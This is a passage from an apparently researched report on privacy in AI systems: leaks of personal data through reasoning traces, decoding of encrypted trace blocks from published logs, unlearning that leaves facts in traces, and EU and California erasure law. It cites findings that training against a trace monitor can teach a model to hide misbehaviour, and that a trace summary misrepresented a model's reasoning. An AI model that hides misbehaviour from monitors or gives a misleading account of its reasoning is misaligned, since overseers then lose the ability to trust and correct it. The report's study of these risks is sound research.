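| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 0% | 36% |

A low figure in the first column can mean that a model rarely repeated the records anywhere, as with Gemma 4 31B, or that it usually repeated them in the answer as well. The second is the main reason Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, scored 7%. Olmo 3.1 32B Think would most mislead an operator who reviews only answers, because its answers almost never revealed a record, while half of its replies had someone's record in the trace.

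Adding the instruction "Do not repeat any personal data in your reasoning either" did not significantly reduce trace-only leaks in any model tested, and in Olmo 3 7B Think these leaks rose from 13% to 17%. When asked about a form deadline, which had nothing to do with anyone's data, that model also repeated protected records in 32% of its replies, compared with 7% or less for the other models.

One experiment comes close to simulating a deletion. In the first exchange, the trace contained another person's record but the answer withheld it. Otroshi Shahreza then removed the record from the prompt but left the trace in the conversation history, and the user asked what the model had found when it looked the person up. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the removed record in 8 of 57 conversations, Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, and Qwen3 8B in 2 of 107. The four other models tested never did. These rates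 are low, but anyone who removed the record from the prompt would have expected the model to have no access to it.

The records were synthetic, and all the models had open weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models. The leak counts are probably too low. Two language models that rechecked samples of the traces found more leaks than the automatic check, partly because they counted mentions that the check was designed to ignore.

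Evidence on commercial models' traces is thinner because outsiders usually can't read them. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, gave models a secret to reveal only to users who supplied the right password. When users asked plainly without the password, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never disclosed the secret or the password in their answers. Sam and colleagues couldn't check those models' traces, but they report that the traces they could read often leaked confidential information.

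Puerto and colleagues later measured this with the same test, on a scale where 100 means no leaks. The open model Qwen 3 14B scored 99.9 for its answers and 11.8 for its traces. The scores aren't exactly comparable, since the first covers only the password while the second also covers the secret, but that can't explain most of such a large gap.

### Facts the user never wrote

A trace can also contain facts that appear nowhere in the user's data. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies AI agents, which are models that use software tools such as calendars and databases to carry out tasks. In one example, a user asks an agent to prepare an expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. None of these reveals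 much alone, but together they suggest that the user is looking for a new job.

Qiao and colleagues wrote 1,000 test cases like this, in which the agent could finish the task without mentioning the sensitive conclusion. In a revised version of the study, they ran four recent models with reasoning switched on. The conclusion appeared in 82.4% of traces and 81.4% of answers. Of the 4,000 trace-answer pairs, it appeared in both parts of 2,855, only in the trace of 440 (11.0%), only in the answer of 402, and in neither part of 303.

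With reasoning switched off, the same models leaked the conclusion in 89.4% of answers. As in *Leaky Thoughts*, the answers leaked somewhat less with reasoning on, but the reasoning traces leaked too. Gemini-3.5-Flash had the lowest leak rate in its traces, 67.7%, possibly because Google's API returns a condensed version of the trace.

These rates are weak evidence of how often agents draw such conclusions in ordinary work, because Qiao and colleagues built every case so that the agent could draw one. A stored conclusion can remain after its sources are deleted. If the user deleted the calendar entry, the contact and the search history, a saved trace could still contain the conclusion that they were thinking of leaving their job, and a search of the trace for the deleted text might find no match.

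### Filtering traces before storing them

A service could filter personal details out of each trace before saving it. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) tested several such filters in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, and the attackers they considered included people who later gain access to stored traces or logs. They put 11 types of made-up personal data into prompts for six models, told the models not to restate it, and then asked for it. They counted it as a leak if a marked detail from the prompt reappeared in the output.

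The models leaked the data in an average of 52.3% of tests when the prompt asked for it plainly, and 86.3% when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Some of the details they leaked least often in the plain tests leaked in nearly all the step-by-step ones. For example, Llama 3.3 disclosed social security numbers in 4% of the plain tests and all of the step-by-step ones.

This experiment is weaker evidence about hidden traces than the two before it. Ahrend and colleagues asked for the reasoning as part of the reply and counted leaks in the steps and the final answer together. Their step-by-step prompt also required a fixed output format, which may itself have made the models more compliant.

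The study compared four kinds of filter: fixed rules, a classifier based on word frequencies, a model that recognises names and similar entities, and a language model acting as judge. None was best for every model. The fixed rules look for features such as the "@" in an email address or a long string of digits, so they would miss "lithium" and "bipolar". A judge model might catch those words, but then a second model has to read the customer's diagnosis, and the service must decide how long to keep the judge's records.

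### Encrypted traces in published logs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer return full reasoning traces in readable form, partly to prevent competitors from training models on them. Developers may instead receive the traces as encrypted blocks. They sometimes publish complete logs of their sessions with AI agents, for instance to let others reproduce an experiment, and these logs often still contain the blocks.

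*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that the blocks were not bound to the user or session that produced them, which let outsiders recover the text. In August 2026, the researchers reported decoding 315,320 blocks from 6,708 logs on GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where people share code and AI datasets. They used a language model to flag private information in the decoded text.

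The blocks contained 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials. Much of the personal information belonged to invented people because many of the logs recorded benchmark tests. The credentials were a more immediate danger. From real user sessions alone, the researchers recovered 33 passwords and 62 API keys, which let a program use a service under someone else's account. They also found 30 personal email addresses.

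Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, far below the rates in the laboratory tests. This is unsurprising, since most of those tests asked about personal data and these logs came from people who meant to publish them. But the logs averaged 47 blocks each, and 4.9% of the logs had a private item in at least one block. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more of these items, though they didn't examine any such logs.

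A separate count, limited to genuine user sessions, covered 704 private items, 64 of which appeared nowhere in the visible chat. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the model may have drawn such an item from its memory of earlier conversations, or that the user may have removed it from the visible text before publishing but been unable to remove it from the encrypted block. The second would be a clear case of a trace preserving deleted data, but the study doesn't establish how many of the 64 items users had removed.

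Requests to clean up a session repeatedly caused leaks. When a user asked an agent to anonymise the conversation, the model reread the history and listed the values it was supposed to remove in its hidden reasoning. In one log, a coding agent preparing a project for publication wrote out the API keys it needed to remove first. The user would have seen a clean project and had no way of knowing that the keys were still in the log.

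Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to compare with the decoded text, so some of it may be inaccurate. In a separate test, the length of the decoded text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported for most problems, which suggests that little was missing or invented.

### The providers' response and the proposed fixes

The cryptographer Matthew Green (not the Green of *Leaky Thoughts*) had already told providers in May 2026 that the blocks worked outside their original conversations. He says the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. Panfilov and colleagues reported their findings before publishing them. They say all the model providers acknowledged the report and the attacks then stopped working. They attribute this to changes the providers made, but don't describe the changes. Both accounts come from the researchers, not the companies.

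If the changes hold, outsiders can no longer read the blocks that are still online, but anyone who decoded them earlier may have kept the text. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to strip all reasoning blocks from a log before sharing it if the agent had access to anything private.

They also propose more lasting fixes. A provider could keep traces on its own servers and give the developer only a random identifier. Encrypted traces would then no longer circulate, but the provider would have to store every trace and look it up when needed. The pharmacy can erase a block in its own database, but it would have to ask the AI company to erase a trace on the company's servers.

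Alternatively, providers could cryptographically tie each block to one user and one conversation, and reject it anywhere else. Developers would still store the blocks. However, software often shortens long conversations or switches models partway through, so strict binding could invalidate legitimate blocks. Providers could also watch for accounts that reuse blocks suspiciously and revoke those blocks.

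The simplest way to protect privacy is to delete the trace as soon as the model has answered. Several providers support this, and recent models in the Qwen family have a setting for it. Without the trace, the model has to redo any reasoning it needs in the next turn, and nobody can examine the original reasoning later.

### What hiding a trace cannot do

Encryption doesn't keep a trace from the provider, which has the key, or from a court that orders the provider to produce it.

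The model also has to read the trace to use it, so, as Panfilov and colleagues point out, anyone who can talk to the model might persuade it to repeat what it read. Green and colleagues tested this on open models by adding a request to repeat the reasoning. In 24.7% of cases, this revealed at least one personal fact that a similar request for the model's instructions had not. Even without an attacker, an average of 5.55% of the models' answers contained stray reasoning, and for s1-32B it was 26.4%.

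A hidden trace can still reveal information through the answer. Otroshi Shahreza asked Qwen3 32B whether particular people had a mental-health diagnosis. The model refused to answer for 75% of those who did and 25% of those who didn't, and it answered "no" for most of the remaining people without one. In its reasoning, it checked the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse. Someone who saw only the refusals could therefore make a good guess at who had a diagnosis, even if they read them in a log after the operator had deleted the records.

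Hiding traces also makes users' data harder to delete. The pharmacy can't search an encrypted block for a customer's name, so when she asks it to delete her data, it can't tell which blocks mention her. It has to delete every block from her sessions, and her details may remain in blocks from other people's sessions.

Users who can't read the trace see only a summary, if the provider offers one. Panfilov and colleagues found many summaries that misrepresented the reasoning. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to work through a geometry problem step by step, but the decoded trace began with the model recognising the problem and giving the correct answer. Users can't rely on such summaries to find out which personal details the model used.

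Panfilov and colleagues argue that hidden traces let a model reason about harmful subjects without passing the information on, but also prevent users from noticing privacy leaks or malicious instructions that someone has planted in a shared log. On safety grounds alone, they favour letting users see the full reasoning, and they suggest that providers consider stopping encryption for older models. If the traces were readable, the pharmacy could find and remove its customer's diagnosis, but a thief who copied the pharmacy's database could also find it.

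### Training models to leave personal data out

If traces contained fewer personal details, it would matter less who could read them. Since telling models to leave the details out doesn't work, Puerto and colleagues tried training them to follow instructions about their reasoning. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written for school maths problems and had another model rewrite them to fit instructions, such as reasoning in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein. None of the instructions mentioned privacy. The researchers wanted to see whether a model that learned to obey these instructions would also obey one about personal data.

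Training on about 1,000 such examples was enough to make traces follow instructions better, but it made answers follow them worse. Puerto and colleagues solved this with two small sets of add-on weights for each model. The software loads one set while the model reasons and swaps it for the other when the answer begins, with almost no delay.

They tested the method on six open models of 1.7 to 14 billion weights, using the password test and a collection of chatbot conversations with private details marked. The privacy score, which combines traces and answers, rose by an average of 21.65 points out of 100 on the password test and 22.69 on the conversations. Qwen 3 14B gained the most, rising from 41 to 93 on the password test. The smallest model, Qwen 3 1.7B, fell from 42 to 23 on the same test.

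The six models also became much worse at maths, with their average accuracy on problems harder than the training ones falling from 38% to 22%. But on the password test, four of the six became slightly or clearly better at giving the secret to users who had the right password. Puerto and colleagues blame the maths result partly on their small training set and partly on a conflict, also found by other researchers, between reasoning well and following instructions. They expect a provider with far more training data to lose less accuracy, but they haven't tested this.

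The method is also more likely to help with details that a model doesn't need. The restaurant assistant can decide not to share someone's age without writing the number down, but the pharmacy's chatbot can't work out whether ibuprofen is safe to take with another drug if its trace calls that drug only "a medicine". Following the privacy rule completely might therefore lead to a worse or even dangerous answer.

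Changing how models write their reasoning traces may also make the traces less reliable as evidence. Safety teams read traces for signs of misbehaviour, and this works only if a trace reflects what led to the model's actions. Puerto and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bowen Baker and colleagues found that training a model against a monitor of its traces can teach it to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping. They also cite Tomek Korbak and colleagues, who warn that pressure on the style and format of traces could make them less reliable for monitoring.

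Puerto and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training models to imitate examples, without training them against a monitor or to suppress a particular behaviour. They advise caution about using reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method in Baker's study. The distinction is reasonable, but their experiments measured leaks and usefulness, not whether an overseer could still detect misbehaviour. They acknowledge that no one knows how much pressure of this kind training can put on traces before they stop being useful to monitors.

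The way they measured leaks adds to the uncertainty. Their software searched each trace for the exact wording of the marked secrets, so a model could improve its score by paraphrasing. A trace that called lithium "her mood stabiliser" would pass the test but still reveal the diagnosis to a human reader. An automated monitor checking for dangerous drug combinations, however, might no longer recognise the drug.

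## Do reasoning traces reveal training data, or data a model was made to forget?

A deleted fact can reappear in a reasoning trace because the model may copy it from the prompt or recall it from its weights, if the fact was in its training data. A fact stored in the weights can appear in a new trace even after a service deletes every log. Experiments show that models trained to forget something often keep it out of their answers but still write it in their traces. There is much less evidence on how often ordinary traces repeat training data, and trying to recover a particular person's chat this way would probably fail in most cases.

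### Memorisation and unlearning

A model has memorised a text if it can reproduce it, but researchers need a stricter rule to count cases. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), a text counts as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, outputs the next 32 exactly. According to *ParaPO* (2025), larger models memorise more, and repetition makes a text more likely to be memorised. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes long, nearly word-for-word passages of books that researchers extracted from four commercial models. A match doesn't always prove memorisation, because models can sometimes complete a text exactly without having seen that exact text in training (*Train Once, Answer All*, 2025).

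Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining without the data would achieve this, but it costs too much for large models. Most methods instead adjust the existing weights θ to minimise

ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + γ ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

D_f is the data to forget and D_r the data to keep. The loss ℓ_f penalises signs that the model still knows D_f, ℓ_r penalises damage to what it knows about D_r, and γ balances the two losses. Developers of these methods have usually checked only the model's answers.

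### Clean answers and leaking traces

In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove hazardous knowledge, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, from two open reasoning models. They started with an established method, representation misdirection unlearning (RMU), which pushes a model's activations on hazardous text towards a random vector and keeps its activations on other text close to their original values.

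RMU reduced the smaller model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material from 61.8% to 30.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but 19.7% of its traces still contained sensitive information. A judge model counted a trace as leaking if it supported the right answer, correctly ruled out a wrong one, or added relevant knowledge, so not every leak revealed the answer. Wang and colleagues do not report how often a leaking trace came with a wrong answer.

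In their remedy, R²MU, they split the hazardous text into segments, had the model reason about each one, and pushed the activations for that reasoning towards the random vector too. They also kept the model's activations on a set of worked maths problems close to their original values.

| Model | Method | Leaking traces | Correct hazardous answers | Reasoning tests | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
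| 8 billion weights | None | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| | RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| | R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| 14 billion weights | None | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| | RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| | R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

Without the maths problems, the smaller model scored zero on all three reasoning tests, whereas R²MU lowered reasoning scores by at most 2.7 points when they were included. General knowledge scores fell by five to seven points, but they fell just as much under RMU, so cleaning the traces caused almost no further loss.

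Personal data is a different problem, because the model has to forget facts about individuals rather than a whole subject. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) built a test from 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions about each and a reasoning trace for every answer. The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight model on all of this data, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. The model could know about these fictitious authors only from this training.

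One method, Answer IDK, trains the model to answer "I don't know" but does not train it to change its reasoning. When the model had to forget 1% of the data, it scored 0.92 out of 1 for forgetting in its answers but 0.08 in its traces. These scores combine several measures of similarity, so they are not shares of cases. Yoon and colleagues also tried training the model to reason its way to "I don't know", which raised the trace score to 0.53 but lowered the answer score to 0.68. This version scored 0.60 on material it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.68 under Answer IDK. They did not test this version's maths.

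A clean trace doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the facts, either. After four rounds of training to refuse outright, the model seemed to have lost them completely. But when Yoon and colleagues forced it to skip its reasoning, its answers again overlapped heavily with the ones it was meant to forget.

### Later tests of the remedies

Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, found that the model released with R-TOFU scored 0% on school maths problems before any unlearning, compared with 62% for the model it was built from. They trained a replacement that kept its maths ability. On that model, Answer IDK scored 0.93 for answers and 0.25 for traces, so damage to the released model does not fully explain the gap.

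They also collected 260 questions about real public figures' private information that an unmodified DeepSeek model had memorised, and tried to make the model forget the answers to half of them. The leak score is a judge model's average rating of how much the traces revealed.

| Method | Correct answers, facts to forget | Leak score of traces | Correct answers, facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.79 | 79% |
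| Answer IDK | 5% | 0.64 | 10% |
| R²MU | 35% | 0.45 | 70% |
| CiPO | 32% | 0.44 | 81% |

Answer IDK removed nearly all the correct answers, but the traces revealed almost as much as before. Even if the trace for every remaining correct answer was rated 1, the other traces must have averaged at least 0.61. On a second model, 26% of answers were still correct after Answer IDK, and the leak score was 0.85.

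Li and colleagues propose a remedy called CiPO, in which the model generates a false answer and reasoning to support it. They then train the model to prefer this output to its current replies, repeating the comparison as those replies change. In the tests with fictitious authors, accuracy on school maths fell from 62% to between 56% and 61%. About a third of the answers about real people were still correct, although Li and colleagues describe the removal as complete. The method also trains a model to make false statements about real people, which could harm them in a different way.

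Maccoby and Wang (2026) got much worse results from R²MU in *REDaCT*. On 95% to 100% of questions about the authors it was meant to forget, the model produced incoherent or repetitive text instead of an answer. However, they started from the damaged R-TOFU model and used settings that Wang and colleagues had chosen for hazardous knowledge, so the result probably exaggerates the harm. Li and colleagues tested R²MU on their sounder model, where it lowered maths accuracy from 62% to between 49% and 57%.

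Maccoby and Wang's own method, REDaCT, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier reads the trace sentence by sentence and cuts it off at the first leak. The software then inserts learned vectors that steer the model towards a refusal. In the main tests, no answer leaked, the traces scored at least 0.98 out of 1 for forgetting, and performance on other material barely changed. Replies to questions about the forgotten authors took 5.9% longer.

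This hides the facts from someone who sees only the final output. The model still knows them, and when it had to forget 10% of the authors, the classifier found a leak in the first trace for all 400 questions. A service that logged those first traces would be storing the data it had promised to remove. Training the classifier also requires the data that the operator is supposed to forget.

The problem was still unsolved in November 2026. In *ShadowBench* (2026), models that had supposedly unlearned well-known people reconstructed the person's name in their reasoning traces in over 74% of cases. The models never reconstructed the names of obscure people, but they still scored 60% to 90% on the benchmark's measure of what they knew about those people.

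Successful unlearning can itself leak information. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reports that an attacker can sometimes work out from a model's behaviour which item it was made to forget. For example, if a model answers questions about a hundred patients' medicines but refuses to answer about one other patient's, the refusal suggests that this patient asked for data to be deleted.

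### Training data in ordinary traces

Few studies have measured verbatim training data in reasoning traces, and no one appears to have published a rate for traces from commercial models in everyday use. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They gave open models only the marker that opens a user's turn and let them continue. The models wrote questions and answers identical or very close to examples from the later stages of their training, including reinforcement learning questions with their reasoning traces.

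Barbero and colleagues compared texts by their embeddings and estimate that character-by-character comparison would have missed at least nine in ten of the matches. In one case, a model reproduced a maths problem with different wrong options. The two versions had a similarity of 0.99 out of 1 by embedding, but 0.70 by character matching. The looser embedding standard makes sense for detecting a copied dataset, but it could also count a text as a match when someone's name had changed. The attack requires control over the conversation markers, which companies with closed models don't normally give users.

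Strict matching gives much lower figures. *Mimir* (2026), a reasoning model with under two billion weights, reproduced exact runs of 50 or more tokens from 0.0002% to 0.015% of the training documents its developers checked. They caution that longer or better-chosen prompts might extract more.

Traces can also reveal that a text was in the training data without repeating it. In *When Reasoning Leaks Membership*, Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage and asked for the next word. They then checked whether the reasoning looked more like recall, as in traces about famous proverbs, or guesswork, as in traces about vague, made-up sentences. On Claude Sonnet 4, this method scored 0.67 to 0.73 on two measures where guessing scores 0.5, while the same method applied to answers scored 0.51 to 0.59.

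All the passages that Hu and colleagues treated as unseen came from works published after May 2025. A model's traces might show hesitation on these passages because their contents are new, rather than because the model never trained on them, so the figures may overstate how much the traces reveal about training data. Condensing the traces cut the share of training passages the attack identified from 33% to 5%, with the false positive rate held at 5%.

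Further training can also make a model reveal more of the data it has already memorised. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested models on 200 email addresses of people at Enron, excluding addresses that could be worked out from the person's name by an obvious rule. They then trained the models on harmless trivia that contained no email addresses. DeepSeek-V3.1's recall rose from 15.5% to 37%, while its refusal rate stayed the same. No model produced any of 100 invented addresses, so the gain wasn't due to lucky guessing. The study reports each model at its best point in training, which makes the effect look larger, and it tested DeepSeek with reasoning switched off. It still shows that a privacy test can become outdated when a company trains the model further.

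### When logs become training data

If a provider trains on its logs, text can pass from a log into a model's weights and from there into new logs. Suppose the pharmacy's customer had asked Claude her lithium question directly and had allowed training on her chats. Her chat enters a training run in March, and she deletes it in April. Under Anthropic's terms, the deletion keeps her chat out of later training runs but doesn't remove it from the March one.

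If the finished model had memorised a detail from her chat, it could write that detail in another user's trace in June. That trace might then help train the next model. Leaving her chat out of the new training data would not remove the detail, because the other user's conversation would still contain it. Anthropic's retention terms cover the deleted chat but do not mention text that a model trained on it writes later.

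No one has demonstrated this whole sequence with a real user's chat, but there is evidence for parts of it. Barbero and colleagues argue that training one model on another's output partly trains it on the other's original data. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), models that had learned their own false answers during reinforcement learning still recalled them about as well later in training.

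Under Anthropic's terms, therefore, deleting a chat does not undo what a finished model learned from it, but the model doesn't necessarily contain a copy that someone can look up. Exact extraction usually requires repetition, and a typical chat appears once among an enormous number of others. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) rates text that appeared fewer than four times in training as low risk. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reports that, on the Pythia family of open models, attempts to tell whether a text had been in the training data barely beat guessing. The standard test for memorisation also wouldn't work on the pharmacy customer's question, because it starts from 32 known tokens and her whole question has at most 20.

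The risk is higher for details that a user repeats, such as an address pasted into dozens of chats. The reassuring findings also come mainly from web text used in the first stage of training, while companies may use chats in later stages. Barbero and colleagues found that open models readily repeated data from those later stages. To estimate the risk for one person's chat, someone who knew which chats a commercial model had trained on would need to test that model.

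The customer can't run that test herself. If Claude mentions lithium and ibuprofen to someone else, it almost certainly learned about them from medical texts, and no one could tell from the reply whether her chat contributed. She has more control before training starts, when she can turn off the training setting, delete the chat, or use an incognito chat, which Anthropic does not use to improve its models.

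## What does the law require to be erased, and what does it require to be kept?

In the European Union, people can often make a company erase their personal data, and an embedding stored under a customer's account number almost certainly counts as that customer's personal data. It is harder to decide whether a record counts when it has no name attached and its holder can't easily tell whose it is. Other rules require companies to keep data. The EU's AI Act requires them to keep some logs for at least six months, and in 2025 an American court made OpenAI keep chats that its users had deleted.

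### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to erasure, but not on demand. A person needs one of six grounds:

- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue.
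- The company used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires deletion.
- An online service collected the data from a child.

If the pharmacy relied on its customer's consent to store her question about lithium, she can withdraw that consent and ask for erasure. The pharmacy must act without undue delay, and it normally has one month to tell her what it has done. It must also tell anyone who received the data from it, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

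Even when a person has a ground for erasure, the company may keep data it needs for freedom of expression, public health, or archives and research that deletion would seriously impair. The two exceptions that matter most for AI logs cover data the company needs to meet a legal obligation under EU or national law, or to bring or defend legal claims.

Article 17 of the GDPR applies to data a company computed as well as to data the person supplied. Legislators limited the right to take one's data to another service to data the person provided, but they did not limit erasure in this way. Whether a company must erase an embedding therefore depends mainly on whether the embedding is personal data.

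### When a record counts as personal data

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the company or by another person. What is reasonably likely depends on factors such as cost, time and the available technology.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to IP addresses in *Breyer* (2016). A website operator could not identify its visitors from their IP addresses alone, but it had legal ways to obtain their names through the authorities after a cyberattack, so the addresses could be personal data for the operator. The Court added that a method of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work.

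Suppose the pharmacy stores the embedding of the lithium question beside the customer's account number. The embedding is personal data because it came from her message, the chatbot uses it to find that message again, and the account number identifies her. No one has to invert the embedding to show this.

If the pharmacy removes the account number, inversion becomes relevant, but it may not be enough to identify her. Even a perfect reconstruction would give a sentence about lithium, ibuprofen and a knee that thousands of people could have written. The embedding would identify her only when combined with other information, such as a timestamp that matches a payment. If the message contains her name, inversion alone might identify her, because it can recover names too.

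A company with the model's weights can recover the prompt from activations saved at every position, so for that company the activations should have the same legal status as the prompt. They may not have that status for someone who can't get the weights.

A readable reasoning trace is text, so it needs no special analysis. If it contains the conclusion that a user is looking for a new job, that conclusion relates to the user even if it is wrong. The GDPR also covers inaccurate personal data, and gives people a separate right to have that data corrected.

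An encrypted trace has the same status as a readable one for the provider, which can decrypt it. For a stranger who downloads the trace, its status can change over time. The stranger could realistically have read it before the providers fixed the flaw that Panfilov and colleagues reported, but may have no way to do so now. The pharmacy's position is different because a block it stores under a customer's session is linked to her whether or not the pharmacy can read it.

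A classifier score attached to an account is also likely to be personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers relate to the candidate, and a self-harm score is a similar assessment of what a person wrote. A score such as 0.04 doesn't identify anyone if it isn't linked to an account or a text.

### The same data in different hands

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on September 4, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how the holder's position affects the test. The dispute followed the 2017 rescue and sale of a failing Spanish bank, Banco Popular Español, according to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors.

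The agency collected comments from them and passed some to the accounting firm Deloitte. Datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the agency first replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people. This is pseudonymisation, which means separating data from the information needed to tell whose they are.

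Several people complained that no one had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice overturned the lower court's judgment.

Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) lists three main holdings. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. Pseudonymised data are not always personal data from the recipient's point of view. An organisation's duty to tell people which recipients will get their data applies when it collects the data, so whether the duty applies depends on the organisation's position, not the recipient's.

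The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does. The judgment therefore also affects private companies.

Suppose the pharmacy moves its vector store to a hosting company and replaces each account number with a random code. The host has the vectors and the codes but not the list that links codes to customers. Even if the host inverts the embedding of the lithium question and recovers the exact text, it may not know who asked, so that embedding might not be personal data for the host.

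A single message could change this. If the customer later sends a message under the same code giving her home address for a parcel, anyone who recovers that message can connect the address to her earlier question about lithium. The host's position therefore depends on everything stored under the code.

The pharmacy's own duties stay the same throughout. Because it has the list, the embeddings are personal data for the pharmacy. It must tell customers that the host will receive them, and it must have the host delete its copy when Article 17 applies.

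### What regulators have said about models and vectors

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered whether an AI model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) gives no general answer. For a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must both be "insignificant":

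- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They should also review the company's own evidence, such as how it limited personal data in training and how well the model resists attacks. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that this evidence has to cover model inversion, an attack that recovers training data from a model.

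The Opinion is about models, not the embeddings or caches that a service makes from a conversation. But the question is similar, since in both cases a company says that numbers computed from text no longer contain personal data. If a regulator applied the same standard to embeddings of names or medical notes, it would be hard to call the risk insignificant, given the published recovery rates.

Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* describes an older test that the Opinion uses. Under this test, data may be anonymous if no one can single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about them. A vector store can fail the test even if no one fully inverts its embeddings. It is built to find related texts, so someone could use it to link messages that mention the same rare illness, or compare a stored message with labels such as "psychiatric medicine".

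Regulators have differed on whether AI models store personal data. In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not, because their tokens and the relationships between them lack information about individuals. On that view, people can demand erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not changes to the model. Five months later, the EDPB took a case-by-case approach, which leaves less room for such a general conclusion.

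No regulator appears to have published a decision on whether a text embedding is personal data. The closest precedent is the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a company that had kept users' photos after they deactivated their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete those photos, the "face embeddings" of users who had not agreed to their use, and the models it had developed with users' photos or the embeddings.

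The order shows that a regulator can require deletion of vectors as well as the files they were made from, but it doesn't settle whether European law requires the same for text embeddings. The Commission was enforcing a ban on deceptive business practices, and the order covered face embeddings, which are designed to recognise people. Text embeddings are designed to find similar texts.

Guidance on the holder's position is also changing. In January 2025, the EDPB's draft guidelines on pseudonymisation treated coded data as personal even when a different person had the key, which is hard to reconcile with the later judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data so that the same data could be personal for one holder but not for another. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed this in February 2026, arguing that the change would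 go beyond the Court's case law and significantly narrow the definition.

### Does inversion research settle the question?

On one reading, inversion research makes embeddings of people's messages personal data wherever they are stored. Recital 26 of the GDPR takes into account available technology and the means other people could use to identify someone, not just the company's own. Tests of inversion on commercial encoders therefore also measure how realistic one of those means has become.

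That argument has two weaknesses. The attacks recover text, which doesn't always identify its writer. And a thief who inverts a stolen index is breaking the law, while *Breyer* excludes prohibited methods. The EDPB is stricter on the second point. In its Opinion, it expects companies to consider unintended third parties who gain access to a model.

On the other reading, whether vectors are personal data depends on who holds them and what else that person has. *EDPS v SRB* supports this reading, and it fits the experiments, where recovery depended heavily on what else the attacker had. But a holder's position can change quickly. Someone who can't identify the encoder today may be able to tomorrow, and one leaked customer list could link a million vectors to names.

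The second reading describes the law after September 2025 better, and inversion research provides some of the facts needed to apply it. The two readings usually give the same result for the pharmacy, because it has the encoder, the account numbers and often the original text. They differ when an outsider, such as a researcher, receives vectors without labels. Even then, a company that calls the vectors anonymous should be able to show what that outsider could recover.

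### California's definition

AB 1008 amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to state that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems that can output personal information. The amendment has been in force since January 1, 2025.

The list does not mention embeddings, but a vector resembles a compressed file if someone can recover a named person's message from it. The amendment makes it harder for a company to argue that information stops being personal once software turns it into numbers. Information still counts as personal only if it relates to, or could reasonably be linked to, a particular consumer or household.

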